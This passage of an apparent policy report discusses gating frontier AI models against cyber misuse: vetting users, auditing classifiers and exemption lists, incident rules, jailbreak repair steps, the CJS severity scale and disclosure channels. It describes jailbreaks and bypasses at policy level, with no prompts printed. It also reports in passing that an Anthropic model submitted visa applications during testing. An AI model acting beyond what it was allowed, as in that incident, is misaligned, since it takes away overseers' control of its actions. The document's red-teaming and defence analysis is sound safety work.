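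One reply is that developers were already making this judgement when they blocked everyone. Defenders are better off if they can apply, and Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. It also publishes detailed lists of the evidence it accepts, which is close to Wybitul's proposal that users should know the requirements in advance.

Wybitul's comparison with banking suggests that AI developers could share a standard for checking applicants. Banks run know-your-customer checks under standards from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, while AI developers write their own. With a shared standard, a defender could prove their identity once and use the result with several developers. A rejected applicant could also appeal to the standard instead of relying on the company's discretion. But a badly written standard would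 shut out the same people at every developer that used it.

### What happens to the data?

Vetting requires users to give up privacy when they prove their identity and again when the developer monitors their work. A penetration tester's requests may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed, so logs of those requests would be valuable to an attacker.

A developer could also use the logs to train its models. In October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members with personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing it. Some worried that OpenAI would train models that competed with their own businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. The distinction between training and preventing abuse is reasonable,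 but OpenAI should have made it before asking people to accept the change.

Without any records, a developer would struggle to notice that a vetted user had turned malicious, so it is reasonable to require some monitoring in exchange for fewer safeguards. The developer doesn't have to store all the data itself. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Wybitul proposes that outside companies verify identities, which could similarly spare developers from collecting passports, but users would then have to trust the company doing the checks.

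## Who audits the gate?

Most of what the public knows about a gate comes from the company that runs it. Outsiders can attack a model through its API, but they can't see the list of exempt accounts or the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. Six US developers have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Neither arrangement specifies how auditors should test a gate, so a company could satisfy either one with anything from a thorough inspection to a quick review of its paperwork.

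### Tests and audits

A capability test, such as Anthropic's Firefox trial, measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards off. A safeguard test, like those FAR.AI ran for its leaderboard, measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model with its safeguards on. An organisational audit checks whether the company follows its own rules, for example whether the people who approved a launch had seen the test results.

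A company can do well on both kinds of test and still run a poor gate. Its staff might loosen a classifier the week after the testers leave, or forget to install it on a partner's platform. Checking only the paperwork is no safer. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 breach, but intruders exploited known flaws it hadn't patched.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that outside checks on AI developers were mostly assessments of particular abilities and safeguards, along with general security certifications. It found little evidence that anyone was checking how the companies governed themselves or whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

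Audits can be divided into three levels. Model-level audits cover the model's abilities and its classifiers. They are expensive, and their findings go out of date quickly as new jailbreaks appear. System-level audits cover access controls, monitoring and incident response, which change more slowly. Governance-level audits cover who makes decisions and on what information. They cost the least and their findings stay accurate longest, but they can miss that the technology doesn't work. No level can replace another. For example, a system-level audit can establish whether a company would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

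### What an audit should cover

The table lists what an auditor of a gate would need to examine. Several of the checks come from Gomez and colleagues.

| What to examine | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|
| Every route to the model | Send the same test requests through the developer's app, its API, each cloud service and the tools its staff use |
| The version in service | Compare its digital fingerprint with that of the version the testers examined |
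| Thresholds | Compare today's settings with the tested ones, and find out who approved each change |
| Missed requests | Plant harmful requests and count how many get through |
| Wrongly blocked requests | Read a random sample of blocked requests |
| Exemptions | Pick accounts from the list and check the evidence behind each one |
| Repairs | Check that each fix deals with the underlying weakness and not only the reported prompt |
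| The release decision | Compare it with the company's own rules, and look for safety objections that nobody resolved |

Amazon and Microsoft both sell access to Fable 5, but neither is among the six companies that agreed to hire auditors. Anthropic's auditor could test the model on their platforms as a customer, but would need the two companies' cooperation to inspect their account checks and logs.

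Harmful requests that the gate allows are the hardest errors to find. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, the middle threshold let one harmful request through. An auditor who read a million randomly chosen allowed requests would have about a 10% chance of finding it. Planting harmful test requests works better. If a gate blocks all 300 planted requests, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of requests like them (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). An unfamiliar kind of jailbreak could still get through, so the company would also need a red team.

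Wrongly blocked requests are much easier to study, because the operator already knows which requests it blocked. In the same example, a random sample of 1,000 blocked requests would contain about 998 harmless ones. If the woman who maintains the shop's website had asked how to install a patch and the classifier had blocked her question, it could be in this sample. The auditor should also count the harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose, because Anthropic's false positive figures leave these out.

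To check exemptions, an auditor could pick 50 verified accounts and find out who has used them and whether the original reason for access still applies. The auditor could not check some accounts fully. Anthropic lets certain organisations use its Cyber Verification Program without data retention, so the company has no lasting record of what they asked.

Missing records can also spoil an investigation. Gomez and colleagues describe an invented audit finding in which routine deletion had removed conversations that investigators needed. The suggested remedy is to keep flagged sessions longer, such as for 90 days. Anthropic usually deletes Mythos-class traffic after 30 days, so it could have the same problem if an attack went unnoticed for a month.

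An auditor of release decisions would look for occasions when the safety framework stopped or changed a launch, such as OpenAI's two-week pause in August. If a framework has never changed a decision, it may have no effect, or no model may have come close to its limits.

### Internal teams, outside testers and government institutes

| | Internal audit team | Outside tester | Government institute |
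|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | A company's own auditors | METR, Apollo Research, FAR.AI | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), UK AI Security Institute (AISI) |
| Access | Potentially everything | What the developer grants, or what any customer can see | What the developer grants, which can include details of its safeguards |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer or the tester's donors | Taxpayers |
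| Power to publish | Reports to the board, usually in private | Depends on the agreement; greater for tests through the ordinary API | Can publish, within limits set by security and any agreement with the developer |

Internal auditors are standard in banks and listed companies. They work for the company but report directly to its board, and they should be independent of the teams that build and launch its products. They can examine very sensitive material because it never has to leave the company's secure systems.

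Outsiders may see internal audit as "marking one's own homework", as Gomez and colleagues put it. Too few people understand both auditing and frontier models. Auditors recruited from a company's safety team may end up checking controls they designed themselves, unless they have to wait before auditing their old work. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. This is a good way to find problems early, but the company still decides what to do about them, and the public may never hear about them.

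Outside testers are more independent but often see less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. METR relied mainly on interviews, written answers and a checklist instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence directly, and it judged where Anthropic's evidence was strong or limited. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had more direct access. OpenAI let it read the internal reasoning of two models, but only for a set period and at a limited rate.

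FAR.AI ran its leaderboard tests through the ordinary API and named the companies whose models failed. It couldn't inspect their exemption lists or release decisions. A tester with deeper access can check them but may have to accept limits on what it publishes, as participants in some bug bounties do.

Government institutes don't need the developer's money, and AISI received details of OpenAI's safeguards that no ordinary attacker would have. But the institutes still depend on the developer for access and time. AISI couldn't verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, for example. The institutes are also exposed to politics, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which shut down Fable 5 in June.

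The Federation of American Scientists proposes research centres, including MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors for pre-release reviews. Their government contracts restrict outside work, which keeps them independent of developers, but their independence from the government is less clear.

Yearly audits will probably be too infrequent to keep up with new models, whoever does them. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover roughly three releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. The paper recommends annual audits for governance and more frequent ones for the riskiest areas. It also describes rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks. Even a rapid review that began on the day of the June export order would have finished in late July at the earliest, more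 than three weeks after Fable 5 returned.

### What the rules require

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Outside check | When it applies | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Companies hire an external auditor or evaluator | Auditor by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027; voluntary | None among the main commitments |
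| California's SB 53 | No audit | In force since January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | No audit | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, audits start in 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | Published in July 2025; companies choose whether to sign | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

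President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) on 29 September. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of Grok. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

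The Accord had no dates until December. Each company will now form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

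The Accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, or leave its biggest risks out of the audit. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. Without a shared standard, a customer would have to read each report closely to learn what the auditor left out.

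The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets audit rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, although the developer can require it to read sensitive documents on site without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

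The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework and met the Act's disclosure rules. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass with weak safeguards. The developer also chooses its auditor and redacts the report before sending it to the state. The developer must explain its redactions, but officials who see only the redacted version would struggle to judge whether the redactions were necessary.

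The Illinois law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Those fines are trivial for a company like Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in June, so the embarrassment of a bad report may matter more. The Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws. The Illinois law lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires equivalent independent audits. The voluntary Accord therefore probably wouldn't qualify.

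The California and New York laws are otherwise very similar to the Illinois one, according to DLA Piper (2026). They require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't require an independent check of what developers publish.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to requiring outside tests of the gate itself. Companies that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. They must also assign responsibility for checking their risk management and report the results to the board, but Gomez and colleagues note that the companies can choose who does the checking.

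The deadlines for reporting incidents are short but apply to few gate failures. In Illinois, a reportable incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 would almost certainly not have counted, nor would a universal jailbreak that a tester reported before anyone used it. A regulator that wants to prevent harm should hear about these cases too.

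In October, the federal government's AI task force told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

### How independent are the checks?

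In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on their safety practices. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts set the grades, using evidence published by 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table shows the companies' grades overall and in the three categories most relevant to auditing.

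| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The index found that even the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. It was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a launch without the executives' agreement. The index recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

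These grades are useful for comparing what companies promise and disclose, but they don't measure how well a gate works. Google DeepMind got the same grade for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro failed FAR.AI's Minimal Standard that month, while the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models passed. The Future of Life Institute also has its own agenda. Companies earn credit on two of its 37 indicators for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

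OpenAI did well on risk assessment partly because it worked with a range of outside testers. But outsiders can learn only so much from tests and documents, so they also need employees to speak freely. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the 737 MAX. Boeing had written procedures, but audits of the actual work found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

Employees who fear punishment will tell an auditor less. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable scores, but found that the company undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

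A developer needs rules about sensitive information, because a description of its classifiers' weaknesses would help attackers. A written agreement on what staff may tell an evaluator, made before the work begins, would protect both sides. The Illinois law will also protect safety staff who disclose violations of it, but it may not protect someone who discusses a worrying test result with an outside evaluator when the company hasn't broken the law.

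### Should examiners work inside the companies?

A resident examiner is an official who works inside a company all year instead of visiting for an annual audit. US regulators station inspectors at nuclear power plants and in the largest banks. At an AI developer, examiners could read the original records, choose which accounts to check and see whether staff follow the rules on ordinary days.

On-site examiners could also give the government reliable information quickly. When officials ordered the Fable 5 shutdown, they didn't have Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. An examiner could have watched staff run Amazon's prompts on those models and reported the results the same day. Officials might still have wanted a pause, but they would have known much more about what the bypass exposed.

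Cost is a reasonable objection. In a sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, auditing a company's cyber capability tests, classifiers and incident response takes 280 working days, more than a year's work for one person. A resident team would need several people with skills that AI companies pay highly for. Limiting the scheme to the few developers with the most capable models would keep the total cost manageable. A regulator could fund the scheme through fees on those developers, who would then pay for the examiners without choosing them. Illinois plans to cover the cost of running its law with similar fees.

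Secrecy is a harder problem. An examiner who knows which attacks get past a classifier is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the most sensitive material in a secure room, on computers with no outside connection, and by giving each examiner only the access their work requires. But the more findings examiners have to keep secret, the less the public can learn about whether the gate works.

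Examiners could also become too friendly with the developer, particularly if they hope to work there later. Regular rotation and a waiting period before they could take a job there would help. Conversely, an administration in a dispute with a developer could use its examiners to look for an excuse to shut down a model. Examiners should therefore have the power to inspect and report but not to halt a release. To stop developers from ignoring them, examiners should be able to publish unresolved findings after a fixed period, without the details that would help an attacker.

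## Who repairs a gate after a jailbreak is found?

The developer of a closed model has to make most repairs itself, because it controls the model and its classifiers. But the person who finds a jailbreak often works elsewhere and may have no safe way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with concrete channels for reporting jailbreaks, and that most channels bound researchers to secrecy.

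Developers will always have gaps to repair, and attackers are looking for them. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

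### From report to repair

A thorough repair has eight steps.

| Step | Who does it | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Report the jailbreak | An outside researcher, a customer, a government tester or the developer's own red team | The developer doesn't accept such reports, or the message never reaches the right team |
| Reproduce it | The developer's safety staff | The report shows a harmful answer but not the method |
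| Rate its severity | Usually the developer | The developer and the researcher disagree |
| Block it temporarily | The developer, sometimes with a cloud company that serves the model | A crude block stops too many harmless requests |
| Retrain the classifier | The developer | Staff need time to prepare examples and train on them |
| Retest the gate | The developer, ideally with an outside tester | The tests cover only the reported prompt |
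| Check false positives | The developer | Staff are in a hurry to finish |
| Tell others who are affected | The developer or the researcher | A confidentiality agreement forbids it |

To reproduce a jailbreak, staff need the method as well as the answer it produced. They run the method many times to see how often it works, then try it on other requests to see how broadly it works. A screenshot on social media rarely gives them enough information to do this.

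A temporary block can be as simple as a stricter classifier threshold. In an invented example, the stricter threshold wrongly blocks another 0.2% of 10 million daily requests, or 20,000 harmless requests a day. If the proper repair takes 20 days, the total reaches 400,000. So a developer should still make the proper repair, even if the temporary block stops the attack completely.

Retraining can make the block more precise. The developer collects examples of the attack, adds harmless requests that resemble it, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. With only one example, the classifier may learn the exact wording and miss a paraphrase. To avoid this, the developer can also train on variants of the reported prompt, using a language model to write many of them in other languages or about other topics. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks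 from a few examples. A jailbreak based on a new idea would still fall outside that class.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 took about three weeks, but the model was offline under a government order for most of that time, so the repair is weak evidence of how fast a developer works in ordinary conditions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that confidentiality agreements hide from the public how quickly companies respond. If developers published their repair times, they should give both the time until the first block and the time until a tested repair. Otherwise, a company could report a crude block on the first day as a finished repair.

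The retest should include the reported prompt, variants of it, new attacks by a red team and a collection of old jailbreaks. The old ones matter because a developer can forget them when it builds the next model. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI described attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that required little skill and succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One was a public jailbreak for the previous model that worked unchanged on the new one. Running a saved list of known jailbreaks before launch would have caught it with little effort.

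After the retest, the developer should compare false positives on ordinary traffic before and after the repair, since the retest doesn't measure them.

The last step is easy to neglect because it does nothing for the developer's own model. But an attacker can switch to a model with weaker safeguards, as FAR.AI warned in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about flaws that could compromise safety or security, attempts to access or manipulate models without permission, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how members were carrying out the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to disclose how much they use the agreement, which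 they could do without revealing any jailbreaks.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A developer with many jailbreak reports has to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and may have to explain the decision to a government. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for this purpose, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. They modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

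CJS has five levels: 0 (none, or "informational"), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The person rating a jailbreak scores it on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
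| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or very easy to find |

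The rating begins with capability gain. If this is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores gives an initial level, which the developer may raise but not lower. The developer might raise it because the weakness will take a long time to repair, or because a single output is dangerous on its own, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak can also become more serious when an attacker combines it with others that the developer hasn't fixed.

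Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. For example, a jailbreak might require an expert prompter but produce exploits that even a professional hacker couldn't write. It would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in a logging tool that a huge number of programs used. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and the model finds the flaw. If no other tool can find it, the attacker gains a way into systems around the world that their owners don't know how to defend. This is a large capability gain, so the jailbreak rates as severe.

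The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0. The model would find the same flaw, but every security scanner now detects it, so the capability gain would be zero.

A CJS rating needs a date because it can change even if the jailbreak isn't repaired. It can fall as other tools catch up, or rise if someone publishes a technique that a researcher had kept secret, which raises the discoverability score. Developers should re-rate their unrepaired jailbreaks from time to time, especially after a leak.

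Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools keeps staff from spending weeks on something anyone can find with a search engine, but it has two drawbacks. The first is that the scale gives less weight to help that only novices need. A thief who can't operate a vulnerability scanner could still use a jailbroken model to break into the systems of a shop that never installed the Log4Shell patch. The Frontier Model Forum found that the industry's own cyber thresholds mostly concern unskilled attackers. A jailbreak could therefore matter under those thresholds and still score low on CJS.

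The other drawback is that weak gates elsewhere can lower the score. If a competitor's equally capable model will answer the same request for anyone, the jailbreak adds little to what attackers already have. The lower score fairly reflects the added risk today, but if every developer reasoned this way, each could use the others' weak gates as an excuse not to repair its own.

A shared scale might have made the June dispute over Fable 5 easier to settle. Anthropic said the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, which would put its capability gain at or near zero. Officials had heard that the same method unlocked much more. With a shared scale, both sides would have known which test to run first, though not who was right.

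### Should developers grade their own faults?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that companies usually rate jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and that a jailbreak with a top rating at one company might hardly matter at another. They argue that companies have a reason to underrate jailbreaks, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before launch. He and Barton-Cooper say that even with FAR.AI's contacts, developers dispute the severity of its findings, set their own repair schedules and don't promise to act.

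Resilient Cyber, a cybersecurity newsletter, similarly argues that CJS, as a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, has the same credibility problem as software vendors scoring their own flaws. The rule against lowering a score only partly solves this, because it applies after someone has scored the axes. The capability gain score most needs a second opinion, because a developer that sets it at zero ends the process there.

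Developers have some good reasons to do the first rating. They can reproduce the jailbreak quickly, they know what the model can do without safeguards, and they can check their logs for signs that anyone has used it. Outside researchers also have an interest in the rating, since a severe finding brings them more attention and perhaps a larger reward. A sensible compromise is to let the developer rate the jailbreak first and the researcher appeal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert hear the appeal using a published set of rules. The company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often it did so.

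In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a shared, CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026). A shared system would make it harder for a company to invent a lenient scale for itself. But the Forum is an industry body, so its members are writing their own rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It would have the same weakness unless outsiders had a real say in its decisions.

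Resilient Cyber would prefer a home such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks and is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges this bias. The founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but NIST, the US National Security Agency and the bank JP Morgan are represented too, so developers would have less control than in a body of their own.

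0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, uses a different score. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts how many models and companies a jailbreak affects, which 0DIN calls the "blast radius", while the breadth axis in CJS counts tasks and targets. A developer deciding what to repair on its own model may not care how many competitors share the fault, but someone coordinating repairs across the industry should. 0DIN uses its score to sort hundreds of submissions a month, according to its *JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community*.

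A severity score alone is a poor guide to which flaws to repair first. Resilient Cyber cites research on software flaws which found that using CVSS severity to measure risk was no better than choosing flaws to fix at random. One reason is that CVSS leaves out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a method that considers factors like these.

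Like CVSS, CJS leaves out some of the context that determines how dangerous a flaw is. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. The developer may not know what a customer has connected to the model, so the customer has to assess that part of the risk. Resilient Cyber doubts that most customers will, because few did so with CVSS.

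### Where can a researcher report a jailbreak?

The table shows the channels that Barton-Cooper and Gleave described in August 2026. Here, weapons jailbreaks are those that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Channel | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons jailbreaks | Bug bounty | Researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
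| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Open programme for Fable 5 | No payment; researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, weapons jailbreaks | Bug bounty | Researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | Its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | Its bug bounty excludes jailbreaks |
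| Meta | No concrete channel | It also excludes jailbreaks from vulnerability reports |

A researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty program for weapons-related jailbreaks, or won't sign its agreement, has no safe official way to report a jailbreak to the developer. Posting the jailbreak online would give it to criminals before the company could block it. Looking for jailbreaks is also risky, because trying to get harmful answers breaks the developers' terms of use. Companies often promise not to take action against people who report security flaws in good faith, but that protection may not cover jailbreaks.

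Anthropic's cyber programme, on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, shows that a more open channel is possible. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers are free to report it to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this channel because of the government's pressure over Fable 5, not because cyber jailbreaks are more serious than biological ones. Biological jailbreaks may also be handled less openly because a leak could do worse and more permanent damage. That would justify handling the prompts and answers more strictly, but not letting fewer people report jailbreaks.

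Anthropic's open cyber channel pays nothing, which is a weakness in the programme. Anthropic has itself written that without well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

#### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that repairs don't have to take long, because a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

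Both claims can be true. Making a model resistant to jailbreaks in general may take years of research, while a developer may be able to block one known technique much sooner. But even if every repair is slow, Google's conclusion doesn't follow from its reason, because researchers would still need a way to tell Google what to repair, and FAR.AI found plenty to report when it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro.

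Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the tools that Google recommends. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. On the legal form, Google asks why the content is unlawful in the user's country and warns that submitting the form doesn't guarantee any action. Neither tool lets the user explain the jailbreak method, which staff would need to know to reproduce it.

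#### The report to xAI

SpaceXAI tells researchers to report problems with its models by emailing a safety address. In October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address and received only an automated reply. The email included screenshots of very harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

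This is one researcher's account of one report, and a company can repair a jailbreak without answering the person who found it. But a researcher who gets no answer can't tell whether the jailbreak still works, and can either keep quiet about it or publish it and risk helping an attacker. A short personal reply with a reference number and a date for the next update would spare them that choice.

Fear of lawsuits may partly explain why developers sometimes don't respond to jailbreak reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's dangers could later help someone prove that the developer was negligent. However, ignoring a report is a weak defence, because the researcher's copy of the email can show that the developer was warned. A law could encourage repairs by giving developers some credit in court for prompt, documented fixes, without protecting developers that ignored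 a warning.

### What confidentiality agreements forbid

Under Anthropic's weapons bounty, participants may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without the company's express consent, even after Anthropic has repaired it. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Neither sets a date after which researchers may disclose their findings.

Some secrecy is necessary, since a working jailbreak for biological weapons could help someone commit murder. But once the developer has fixed it, the main remaining danger is that the same technique works on another developer's model. That is a reason to tell the other developer, but the agreements don't clearly allow it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that researchers who find a jailbreak that works on several companies' models might therefore be unable to tell the others after reporting it to the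 first.

Security researchers used to keep a software flaw secret for a few months while the company fixed it, then publish. In the meantime, they could tell others who were affected. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay them. Some AI researchers seem to agree. When OpenAI opened a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many Hacker News commenters objected to its terms. One said the work was in their field but that signing was "a lot to ask". These forum comments don't show how many skilled people stayed away.

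Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. These agreements would protect the dangerous details about as well as the current terms do, and developers would mainly lose the ability to keep embarrassing results private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want bounties to stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm, because some now run for only a month or two and accept only narrow kinds of attack.

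### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that, in the longer term, an independent clearinghouse receive jailbreak reports for the whole industry. A researcher would prove their identity once and submit the jailbreak. Staff and outside specialists would rate it on a common scale, then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited period to repair their gates before the researcher could publish. They would also fund the researcher's reward and could share training data for new classifiers through the clearinghouse.

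The organisation would publish how common and severe jailbreaks were, and how long each model's developer took to fix them. A customer choosing between two models could then see which company repairs its gate faster.

The proposal follows the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States. Since 1988, CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws, coordinated repairs among the affected companies and published advisories once the fixes were out. Because a company doesn't control the report, it can't keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

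Closed AI models are in one respect easier to repair than ordinary software, because the developer can update its service for everyone at once instead of waiting for customers to install a patch. A jailbreak could therefore be kept secret for less than the few months usual for software flaws. But if one jailbreak affects five models, publishing it after the first repair would expose the other four, so the slowest developer could delay publication. A fixed deadline would put pressure on that developer, and the researcher could name the companies that missed it without revealing the prompt.

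A clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which spies and criminals would want to steal. It could reduce the risk by storing prompts separately from the answers they produce, limiting who can read each report and deleting dangerous answers after experts have checked them. Developers already hold similar collections, but the shared one would cover more models and be more valuable to thieves, so it would need better security than a typical nonprofit can afford.

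An early version of the reporting system already exists. In July 2026, academics at six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a free, open-source tool for sending reports about AI models directly to CERT/CC for coordination. Researchers can use it when a developer has no reporting channel of its own, but the developer can still ignore the report. A government could change this with a modest rule requiring developers to acknowledge each serious report within a few days and tell the coordinator when the repair is ready. For an open-weight model, even a quick repair would not reach the copies that people had already downloaded.

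## Can safeguards survive once a model's weights are published?

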